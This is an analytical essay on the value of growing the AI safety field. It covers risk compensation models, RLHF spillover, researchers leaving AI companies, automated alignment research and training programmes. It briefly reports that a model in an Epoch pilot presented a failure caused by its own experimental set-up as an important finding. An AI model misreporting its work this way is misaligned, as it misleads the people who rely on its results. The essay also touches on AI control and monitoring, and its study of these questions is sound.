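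Bostrom sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then be ready to pause before using it widely. He and Larsen and colleagues agree that extra time is most valuable at the end, but Larsen and colleagues would also lengthen the years before that, while Bostrom would often shorten them. His rates of progress are assumptions, however, and nobody has measured how much faster safety work would go once researchers had the real system. Rapid safety progress also requires trained people. If companies reached the point of pausing in 2027 rather than 2029, the field would have about 910 technical staff to use the pause instead of 1,330.

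A pause could also fail in ways that the model leaves out. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. A government might exempt military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He estimates that such leads are only a few months long. In the scenario above, using a lead of 3.6 months would still remove almost a third of the risk.

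In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations. He argues that it also misrepresents people alive today, many of whom care whether humanity survives them and would never accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, but Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

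Kulveit made a similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not endorse that view as the whole truth. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With 20% risk and 10% progress, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months and would still expect to live another thousand years.

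## The case that more safety research can leave risk unchanged or raise it

The arguments for more researchers and for more time depend on developers keeping the extra safety. Developers might instead respond to it by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. A company with better safeguards may train a more powerful model than it had planned, or release one that it would otherwise have held back.

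In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices, such as seat belts, that American law had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman found almost no overall reduction in deaths, and argued that drivers had responded by driving more dangerously. In some of his data, deaths inside cars fell but pedestrian deaths rose.

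Many later studies found that ordinary drivers took little or no extra risk in safer cars, but studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, found that its drivers took much more. Going slightly faster may win a racing driver the race but saves a commuter only a few minutes. AI companies competing to release the best model may be more like racing drivers.

### One developer with no rivals

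Compensation can cancel the whole benefit of safety research, or more than the whole, even when there is only one developer. Suppose that outside researchers do an amount of safety work S, and the developer then decides how capable to make its system. Call that choice C, measured by how much the developer gains if nothing goes wrong. The chance that humanity survives is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Survival is certain if C is zero, and it becomes less likely as C rises. More safety work makes the fall gentler.

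The developer counts a catastrophe as worth 0 and survival as worth C + k, where k is the value of life without the new system. It chooses C to make P × (C + k) as large as possible. A little more capability raises C + k by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers P by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal:

C = S − k, so P = exp(k/S − 1)

If S is smaller than k, it builds nothing.

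Let k be 1. With S at 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If outside researchers doubled S to 4 and the developer changed nothing, survival would rise to 78%. But the developer can now do better for itself by raising capability to 3, which lowers survival to 47%. The right-hand columns show the results if capability can't go above 3.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Survival | Capability with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
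| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |

Aviation probably followed the pattern in the last column. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and very few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led more people to fly. Once flying was common, airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly, and further improvements made each flight much safer.

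The ceiling is the most important assumption. Without it, the developer can always gain more by pushing further, so it can keep using up any extra safety. If there is a ceiling, research must triple, from 2 to 6, before survival returns to 61%, but every addition after that raises it.

A law could also cap capability. With a cap of 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would have raised the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. In this model, safety research improves survival because capability is restrained, though people often treat the two as rivals for the same staff and money.

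The result also depends on k. If the developer thought life without the new system was as bad as a catastrophe, k would be 0 and survival would be 37% however much research anyone did. If it thought life without the system was even worse than a catastrophe, with k at −1, doubling safety research from 2 to 4 would raise survival from 22% to 29%. A developer with more to lose from a catastrophe is safer at every level of research, but only such a developer can react to more research in a way that raises the risk.

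The survival formula also assumes that doubling the safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk, but some research doesn't have this effect. A safeguard that protects only the moderately capable model a company was about to release anyway gives the company little reason to build a stronger one. This favours work on systems close to release, although there are also reasons to work on the most capable future systems, which are the most dangerous and have fewer people working on them.

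Developers may also misjudge how much safety they have. Suppose S is 2 but the company believes it is 4. It chooses a capability of 3 and expects a 47% chance of survival, but the actual chance is 22%. A researcher who convinced the company of its mistake would raise survival to 61% without inventing a new safeguard. Tests that reveal danger therefore lower risk if people believe them.

Developers can compensate for safety research by moving faster only if the danger was holding them back. If a company is already moving as fast as its chips and staff allow, it can't speed up in response, so safety research lowers risk. This is probably roughly true of most models today. It could change once a company can build something with enormous potential benefits and a large risk, because the danger may then be the main thing holding the company back.

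"If-then" safety policies deliberately tie a model's release to progress in safety research. A company that promises not to release a model without certain safeguards can release it as soon as researchers supply them. That is harmless if the safeguards make the model safe, but if the company's requirements are too weak, better research lets it release an unsafe model sooner.

### When outside work replaces a developer's own

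Outside researchers may also do work that the developer would otherwise have paid for, an effect economists call crowding out. Suppose a company would fund 100 researcher-years of safety work before deciding that more wasn't worth the cost. If a non-profit supplies 20 of them for free, the company can stop after funding 80, and the total is still 100.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that split their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. If its safety work were subsidised, such a company could spend the savings on performance. Field-builders might in effect subsidise developers by training engineers whom the companies would otherwise have trained themselves.

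Outside research can fully crowd out a company's own only if the two are close substitutes. A company is unlikely to pay for a test that may give regulators a reason to delay its product, so a non-profit that runs the test displaces none of the company's own work. Outside work can also make a company's safety staff more productive, which gives the company a reason to hire more of them. Crowding out is most likely for work that companies already want, such as making chatbots follow instructions reliably.

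### When companies compete

Competition gives a company another reason to use safety improvements to move faster. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of companies choosing between safer and more capable systems. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, though not all, and every company and government learns to use it. Several years later, the systems on the market are as dangerous as before.

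In the model, a curve shows the best performance a company can get at each level of safety. The breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company could have the same performance with less danger, or more performance with the same danger as before. If its rivals choose more performance, it will lose customers by keeping its own performance the same, so competition can eliminate the whole safety gain.

The gain remains when companies are at what the model calls the performance boundary, where better performance costs so much that nobody tries for it. Oddly, this means safety research is most reliably useful when companies care little about safety, because they are then already at the boundary. When companies are moderately careful, a small advance may only make them less restrained, and it takes a large one to ensure that risk falls.

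Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that research would raise the total risk in practice, though the one-developer model makes this look easy. The group reasons that an increase would require both an advance that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the competition. It expects compensation to reduce the benefit more often than reverse it. It also notes that its model omits advances that make better performance possible, which would move the boundary and leave room for some compensation.

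Safety work keeps part of its value in a much more detailed model from the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the model, three companies share the danger of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. They put half their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way.

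| Policy in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Racing, with 5% of computing power for safety | 75% |
| Racing, with 25% for safety | 53.6% |
| A common limit on capability research | 4.1% |

The common limit works by extending the 18 months to 69. Giving safety five times as much computing power achieves less, partly because Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns, so the extra power speeds up learning by only about 60%. The 75% starting risk is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the absolute gains would be smaller if the starting risk were lower. But the comparison supports the view that researchers should work on restraint as well as on methods. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety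 controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model every company gains as much from racing as it did before.

### When governments compete

A race between governments can produce sharper reversals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that want to be first to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and may move up a level after every round. It can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

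If there is a disaster, both states get a payoff of −1. The loser of the race gets −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. A state that fears its rival will therefore take more risk to avoid losing, although it would still rather lose than have a disaster.

In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. A state at level 2 has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time it uses the weaker version. The next table shows the effect of research that makes the most powerful versions safer. Stafford and colleagues report that behaviour changes when the danger is about 20% and again when it is about 17%, and the final column follows from their rules and parameter values.

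| Danger each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard draws level, both use the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard draws level, both use the most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version | 17% |
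| 10% | Both always use the most powerful version | 11% |
| 6% | Both always use the most powerful version | 6% |

Cutting the danger from 25% to 16% more than quadruples the chance of disaster, because both states then decide to stop waiting. Once they are using their most powerful versions, each further safety improvement lowers the chance of disaster. Even at 6%, the race is still more dangerous than it was before the research began.

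These figures are for the best case, in which the states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour. They also keep the danger of the weaker version fixed at 5%, and research that reduced that danger too would do more good. Waiting looks attractive in the model because perfect safety is at most two steps away, which nobody can promise for AI. Stafford and colleagues found similar reversals in a version without a perfectly safe level and in another with more than two states.

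Greater enmity between states never makes the race safer, but it does make safety research more likely to help. Hostile states will use the most powerful versions of their technology even when these are very dangerous, so there is less caution for safety research to reduce. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share a partial advance until it is large enough to lower the total risk. Scientists could also make less powerful versions safer, so that states choose those instead.

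### What people do in a simulated race

Direct evidence about such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them, with each person playing a company. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more that round. The player who had moved further by the end won a prize of 100 points.

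The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

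Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found practically no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in an earlier task, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, a small to moderate difference that looks like risk compensation. (One chart's caption gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regression results support this one.) The compensation was far from complete. To cancel a sixfold cut in danger, players would have had to choose Unsafe six times as often, which was impossible because they already chose it so frequently that they were near the ceiling in the models. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group several months after starting the experiment, so its members may have differed in other ways.

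The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In the simpler of the main analyses, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. This suggests that if one company uses its extra safety to move faster, others could follow.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made people less likely to choose Unsafe only when both players had just played Safe, and this result was statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) but not the other (p = 0.113). All these findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved alone. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, which gave these players more reason to be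 careful than a company that can impose most of the damage on others.

### The dispute over human feedback

Safety research can also make AI more capable directly, an effect known as capability spillover. The main example is RLHF, or training on human feedback, which Gleave praised as a safety method that companies adopt willingly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked better. The researchers wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula.

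RLHF turned out to be commercially valuable. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a language model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which started a rush of investment. Critics conclude that safety researchers helped start the race they now worry about. RLHF may also have caused risk compensation, if more reliable behaviour made companies comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back.

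Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended it in January 2023. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits then, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected that companies would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what their models could do, and that progress would have jumped more suddenly once they found out. Finally, he argued that researchers had to get the simplest approach to alignment working before they could study where it fails.

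Christiano's strongest point is that companies would have developed RLHF anyway, since a business selling a chatbot has every reason to ask customers which answers they like. His claim that RLHF mattered little looks weaker after the investment of the following years. But even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, developing it early brought transformative AI forward only by as long as RLHF itself was early, which could be months and is unlikely to be many years.

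With 620 technical staff in the field, bringing transformative AI forward by one month loses roughly 52 researcher-years of safety work, and bringing it forward by six months loses roughly 310. But ChatGPT's release drew many people into the field who might not have joined otherwise. The net effect on risk could go either way, and it would be unfavourable if the main harm was a more intense race to build AI rather than lost research time.

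The dispute shows a drawback in Gleave's advice to aim for safety methods that improve products, because those methods are also the most likely to speed up the industry. Work on detecting a model that hides its intentions is less likely to do so, but companies also have less reason to use the results.

### Whether safety researchers should leave AI companies

Safety researchers may strengthen a developer even if they discover nothing. A company with a respected safety team looks more trustworthy to regulators and can recruit idealistic engineers who would avoid a company that seemed careless. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the EA Forum, advises people not to join the leading developers even to do safety work. It argues that these companies mainly produce more capable models, that none is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment, and that newcomers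 who plan to work only on safety misunderstand the companies' incentives.

This argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). He thought staff at OpenAI, where he had worked before, hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but felt trapped in a race. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

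Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, so the job he left made models more capable. A safety researcher doesn't face quite the same choice. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake. His criticism could equally be a reason to strengthen that work.

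In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) says many of his former colleagues feel that if they leave, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton chose to join METR. He is pessimistic about getting political support for a slowdown while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

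A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, published an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. Bengio also says he used to play down the danger because he wanted to carry on with work he loved. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it.

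Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation, but people who stay at AI companies have interests too, often including valuable shares. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, the main one being that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. Staff also make decisions that outsiders can only advise on, such as what a model learns. Carlsmith, for example, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

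Concerned insiders can also help outside campaigners. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and the public may take this estimate more seriously from someone inside a leading developer. When company heads acknowledge the danger, campaigners can quote them. If all the worried employees left, the remaining staff might say little about the danger.

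Leaving publicly can itself draw attention to AI risk. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's announcement. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to the surge, so it is hard to say how much was due to him. A tenth or a hundredth resignation would probably attract less notice. Irving's case for moving to a government or a non-profit doesn't depend on publicity, though.

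Critics who want safety staff to leave AI companies often say these companies are developing AI as fast as they can. If so, safety research can do little to make the companies less cautious, and risk compensation is a poor reason to stop the research. The case for leaving then has to rest on spillover, the respectability that safety teams lend their employers, or better opportunities elsewhere.

In the one-developer model, the effect of a mass departure depends on how managers respond. Suppose it cut a company's safety work from 4 to 2. If the managers noticed and reduced capability from 3 to 1, the chance of survival would rise from 47% to 61%. If they kept capability at 3, it would fall to 22%.

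## The case that AI systems will do most of the research

The estimates so far mostly assume that people do the safety research. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over most of it, perhaps within a few years. If that happens, even a much larger human field would supply only a small part of the labour. It would matter mainly for the work it had done beforehand, such as choosing problems, developing ways to check results, and designing procedures for handing work to AI systems without losing control of them.

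Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out a plan of this kind. Bowman, who was leading a technical safety group at Anthropic when he wrote it, divides the future into three periods. In the first, people do most of the safety work they will ever do. The second, which he calls "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when AI can replace a person in any remote job. AI labour then speeds up research on both safety and capabilities. In the third, AI systems are far more capable than people, and people can leave any remaining safety problems to them.

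The handover needs a lot of preparation. Developers must be able to get useful work from systems at or slightly above the level of human experts. Bowman doesn't think alignment has to be perfect by then, because these systems won't make the highest-stakes decisions and people will probably catch bad behaviour before it becomes a global catastrophe. But he wants safeguards that would hold even if a system were trying to do harm, and security strong enough to stop all but the most sophisticated states from stealing a model. This work has a deadline, and Bowman warns that the second period could end abruptly.

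In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith explains why he thinks the handover is so important. More capable AI can help build even more capable AI, which he calls the capabilities feedback loop. In the safety feedback loop, people use AI systems that are already safe to improve methods, tests and restraint, which lets them use stronger systems safely. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform safety work but can't yet overpower humanity. If the world can manage only a limited slowdown, he would rather it happen at that stage than earlier.

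### Substitutes or complements

The value of another human researcher depends on whether AI labour replaces people or needs them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the field has 1,000 people and AI labour that does the work of 10,000 more. If either can do the other's job, they are substitutes, and output is the sum of human labour H and AI labour A:

output = H + A

Another 100 people would raise output from 11,000 to 11,100, or by 0.9%.

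Now suppose nobody can rely on a result until a person has checked it, and each person can check the work of k AI researchers. People and AI systems are then complements, and the scarcer of the two sets the limit:

usable output = the smaller of A and k × H

| Invented case | Output with 1,000 people | Output with 1,100 people | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutes | 11,000 | 11,100 | 0.9% |
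| Complements, each person can check 5 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 10% |
| Complements, each person can check 20 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |

The 10% gain assumes that newcomers are as good at checking as everyone else. The gain is smaller if good judgement is as heavy-tailed as other research talent seems to be. In the last row, people can already check everything the AI systems produce, so more checkers add nothing.

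Better ways of checking AI systems' research can increase usable output more than recruitment can. In a field of 1,000 people, if a new tool let each person check the work of six AI systems instead of five, usable output would rise by 20%, as much as it would from adding 200 recruits.

In the logarithmic model used earlier, with 4,000 researcher-years of past work and 2 percentage points of risk removed per doubling, the next researcher-year removes about 0.0007 points. After a year in the substitutes case, the total would be 15,000 and the next researcher-year would remove only 0.0002 points. After a year in which each person could check five researcher-years of AI work, the total would be 9,000, but each extra person would make five more usable and so remove about 0.0016 points. AI labour could therefore cut the value of another researcher by almost three quarters or more than double it,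 depending on which case is closer to the truth.

Carlsmith expects AI labour to fully substitute for human labour in the limit, including what he calls "the limit of trust". The trust condition matters because an AI system could be better than any human at safety research and still need humans to check its work if nobody had good reason to trust it.

### What automated researchers can do now

The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results.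 A separate evaluator scored each method on several benchmarks and rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in technical safety and spent up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not change the results.

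The contest favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods and kept the best, while the people submitted an idea and had no chance to improve it. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how well the method works. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that people refine the methods the agents find.

People would find it hard to compete with the agents on cost even if the agents' ideas were only as good as theirs. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. One person paid $150 an hour for eight hours cost $1,200. Many fellowships train people to do roughly what these researchers did, so the experiment is a reason to expect less from additional people who propose fixes for faults that benchmarks can already measure.

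People still had to decide what to measure. Each fault had three to five benchmarks that measured it in different ways, and Chen and colleagues included a benchmark only after validating it extensively. When agents tried to improve on a single benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

OpenAI has made a broader claim about AI research in general. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had been waiting for. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and has helped solve long-open mathematical problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

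The same families of models do worse at ordinary research work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks its own staff do, such as planning projects and analysing data, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A person who submitted any of the results would have had to revise or redo it.

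One mistake was especially worrying for safety work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write their answers, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 came closest, at about 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have AI systems check each other.

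These scores may soon be out of date. Fable 5.1 had scored 65% only a month earlier, and Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task because that model could usually do it on the first attempt. But the last few points may be the hardest to gain, since Hong and colleagues found that models did best on clearly defined tasks and worst on those that needed judgement.

### Questions without an answer key

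A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, but much of safety research has no equivalent check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is measuring alignment. Researchers can't cause a catastrophe as an experiment, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the real system.

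Another such task is combining the evidence. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three will miss it only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but that figure could be close to 10% if they share a flaw. A forum post on the same paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warns that an assessment can go wrong in this way even when each piece of evidence is sound.

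People make these mistakes too, but there are reasons to expect worse from AI systems, even if they aren't deceiving anyone. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute where Irving used to work, gives four in its summary of the paper. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. AI errors may look unlike human ones, and some AI arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate. Copies of one model have the same training and may share blind spots, so a thousand agents that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

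Formal proof helps with only part of the problem. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. A computer can confirm that a theorem about safety follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem describes the danger people care about. Levine invites mathematicians into the field partly to define and measure such dangers.

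A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared automated research with aviation, where aircraft had flown into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what engineers had specified. Engineers could check an autopilot against its specification, but human-factors researchers from outside the field had to explain how pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing. The commenter worried that it would be just as hard to notice when automated research was answering the wrong question.

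According to Reed, Irving thinks people give too much weight to fuzzy tasks as a limit on AI progress. He also expects theoretical safety research to be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests starting with research that people can verify by experiment or formal methods, and argues that a huge amount of it could help them automate the conceptual work safely. That strategy would still need people who could tell when the early successes were no longer a good guide. *Agenda reflection testing automated alignment* warns that a smooth start could make people complacent, when they already miss errors in what models produce.

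### Forecasts, and how long training takes to pay off

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

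Lifland and colleagues' largest single piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, then projected this forward in several ways.

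| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending what staff report about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

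The methods share some of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. The group's forecasts have also moved quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly earlier dates in August, when even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. A funder could reasonably take 2027 very seriously and still plan for the possibility that AI takes several years longer.

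Suppose a training programme begins in January 2027. In the earlier example of a highly productive supervisor, the field lost half a researcher-year of work for each year that a trainee spent in training. A two-year programme would therefore lose the field one researcher-year per trainee, which a graduate would make up by January 2030. Someone who trained for six months would make up the loss by October 2027. The table shows how long each could work before AI took over the research, assuming human work counted for nothing afterwards.

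| AI replaces human researchers | Work after six months of training | Work after two years of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2027 | 6 months | None |
| Mid-2028 | 12 months | None |
| End of 2030 | 42 months | 24 months |

If these were the only possible dates, the two-year programme would break even only if the latest date had at least a 50% chance. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast should therefore prefer short programmes or help already skilled people change jobs. Forethought's advice for an early arrival is similar.

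Training new researchers would be much more worthwhile if AI labour needed human checkers. If each person could check five AI researchers, somebody who finished training in 2029 could make up for a researcher-year spent on their training in less than three months. The true gain would be smaller, because their supervisors' time would also be worth more. A deliberate slowdown would also make longer training programmes worthwhile. Lifland and colleagues argue for a slowdown because they don't think companies are on course to align such a system.

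### When capabilities speed up too

The companies that could use AI labour for safety can also use it to build more capable AI. The next table shows the effect on the 5-point margin in the earlier illustration if AI speeds up the frontier, the safety range or both.

| Effect of AI labour | Frontier, points a year | Safety range, points a year | Time until the frontier passes the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
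| None | 10 | 6 | 15 months |
| Doubles capability progress only | 20 | 6 | About 4 months |
| Doubles both | 20 | 12 | 7.5 months |
| Doubles capability progress, triples safety progress | 20 | 18 | 30 months |

Speeding up safety and capabilities equally halves the time available. For the frontier to stay within the range indefinitely, AI would have to speed up safety at least 1.67 times as much as capabilities. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubted that safety could keep up even with great effort. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, but alignment only through fallible human opinion. They can also try again after a failed capabilities experiment, while a serious alignment failure may be permanent.

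Carlsmith accepts that automated safety research may fail and that the world might then need a long pause. But he is sceptical of strategies that rely on a pause alone, because he doubts that governments and companies will sustain one for long. He would also use AI labour for more than developing alignment methods. It could find and fix weaknesses in software that a rogue system might attack, or help countries verify that their rivals are keeping an agreement. He admits that people have good reason to distrust a plan to develop AI rapidly and stop just before it causes a disaster.

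Others reject the handover because they think humans must make radical progress on alignment first. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, doubt that ordinary human researchers can make that progress. They would pause AI development long enough to enhance human abilities, perhaps through brain emulation. On this view, training thousands more alignment researchers would achieve little unless some of them helped bring about the pause.

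### Who would judge the work

People who still want to expand the field usually reply that somebody has to judge what the AI systems produce, and that good judgement takes time to acquire. A government that receives a 10,000-page safety assessment written by a company's AI will need people from outside the company who can find the weak points. If the field waits until AI labour is abundant before training them, they will be ready too late.

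This reply supports training research fellows differently from how most are trained now. Chen and colleagues' agents did the kind of work involved in proposing a new way to reduce flattery for $4 an hour. People who will check AI-written research would need practice in choosing what to measure, reproducing results and spotting conclusions like GPT-6 Astra's, which presented a flaw in the set-up as a discovery. Programmes could test this skill by planting errors in AI-written research and counting how many their fellows find.

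Human checkers may also not be good enough. If AI systems produce arguments that people can't follow, a hundred more reviewers may approve the same bad result as the first hundred. Extra people would then help only if they developed checks that don't require following the argument, or persuaded developers not to act on work that nobody could verify.

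## What training programmes add that would not have happened anyway

People disagree about what the field lacks most, but nearly all of them want someone trained, whether to do research, argue for a slowdown or check the work of AI systems. A programme adds to the field only if some of its graduates would otherwise have entered it later or not at all. If it mainly picks people who were already on their way in, its graduates' success is mostly evidence of good selection.

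### Putting a number on the difference

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has run several such programmes, published models of what they add. As *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains, the unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done today by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. For each participant:

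QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral runs over 60 years. The modellers work it out once with the programme and once without, and the difference is the benefit.

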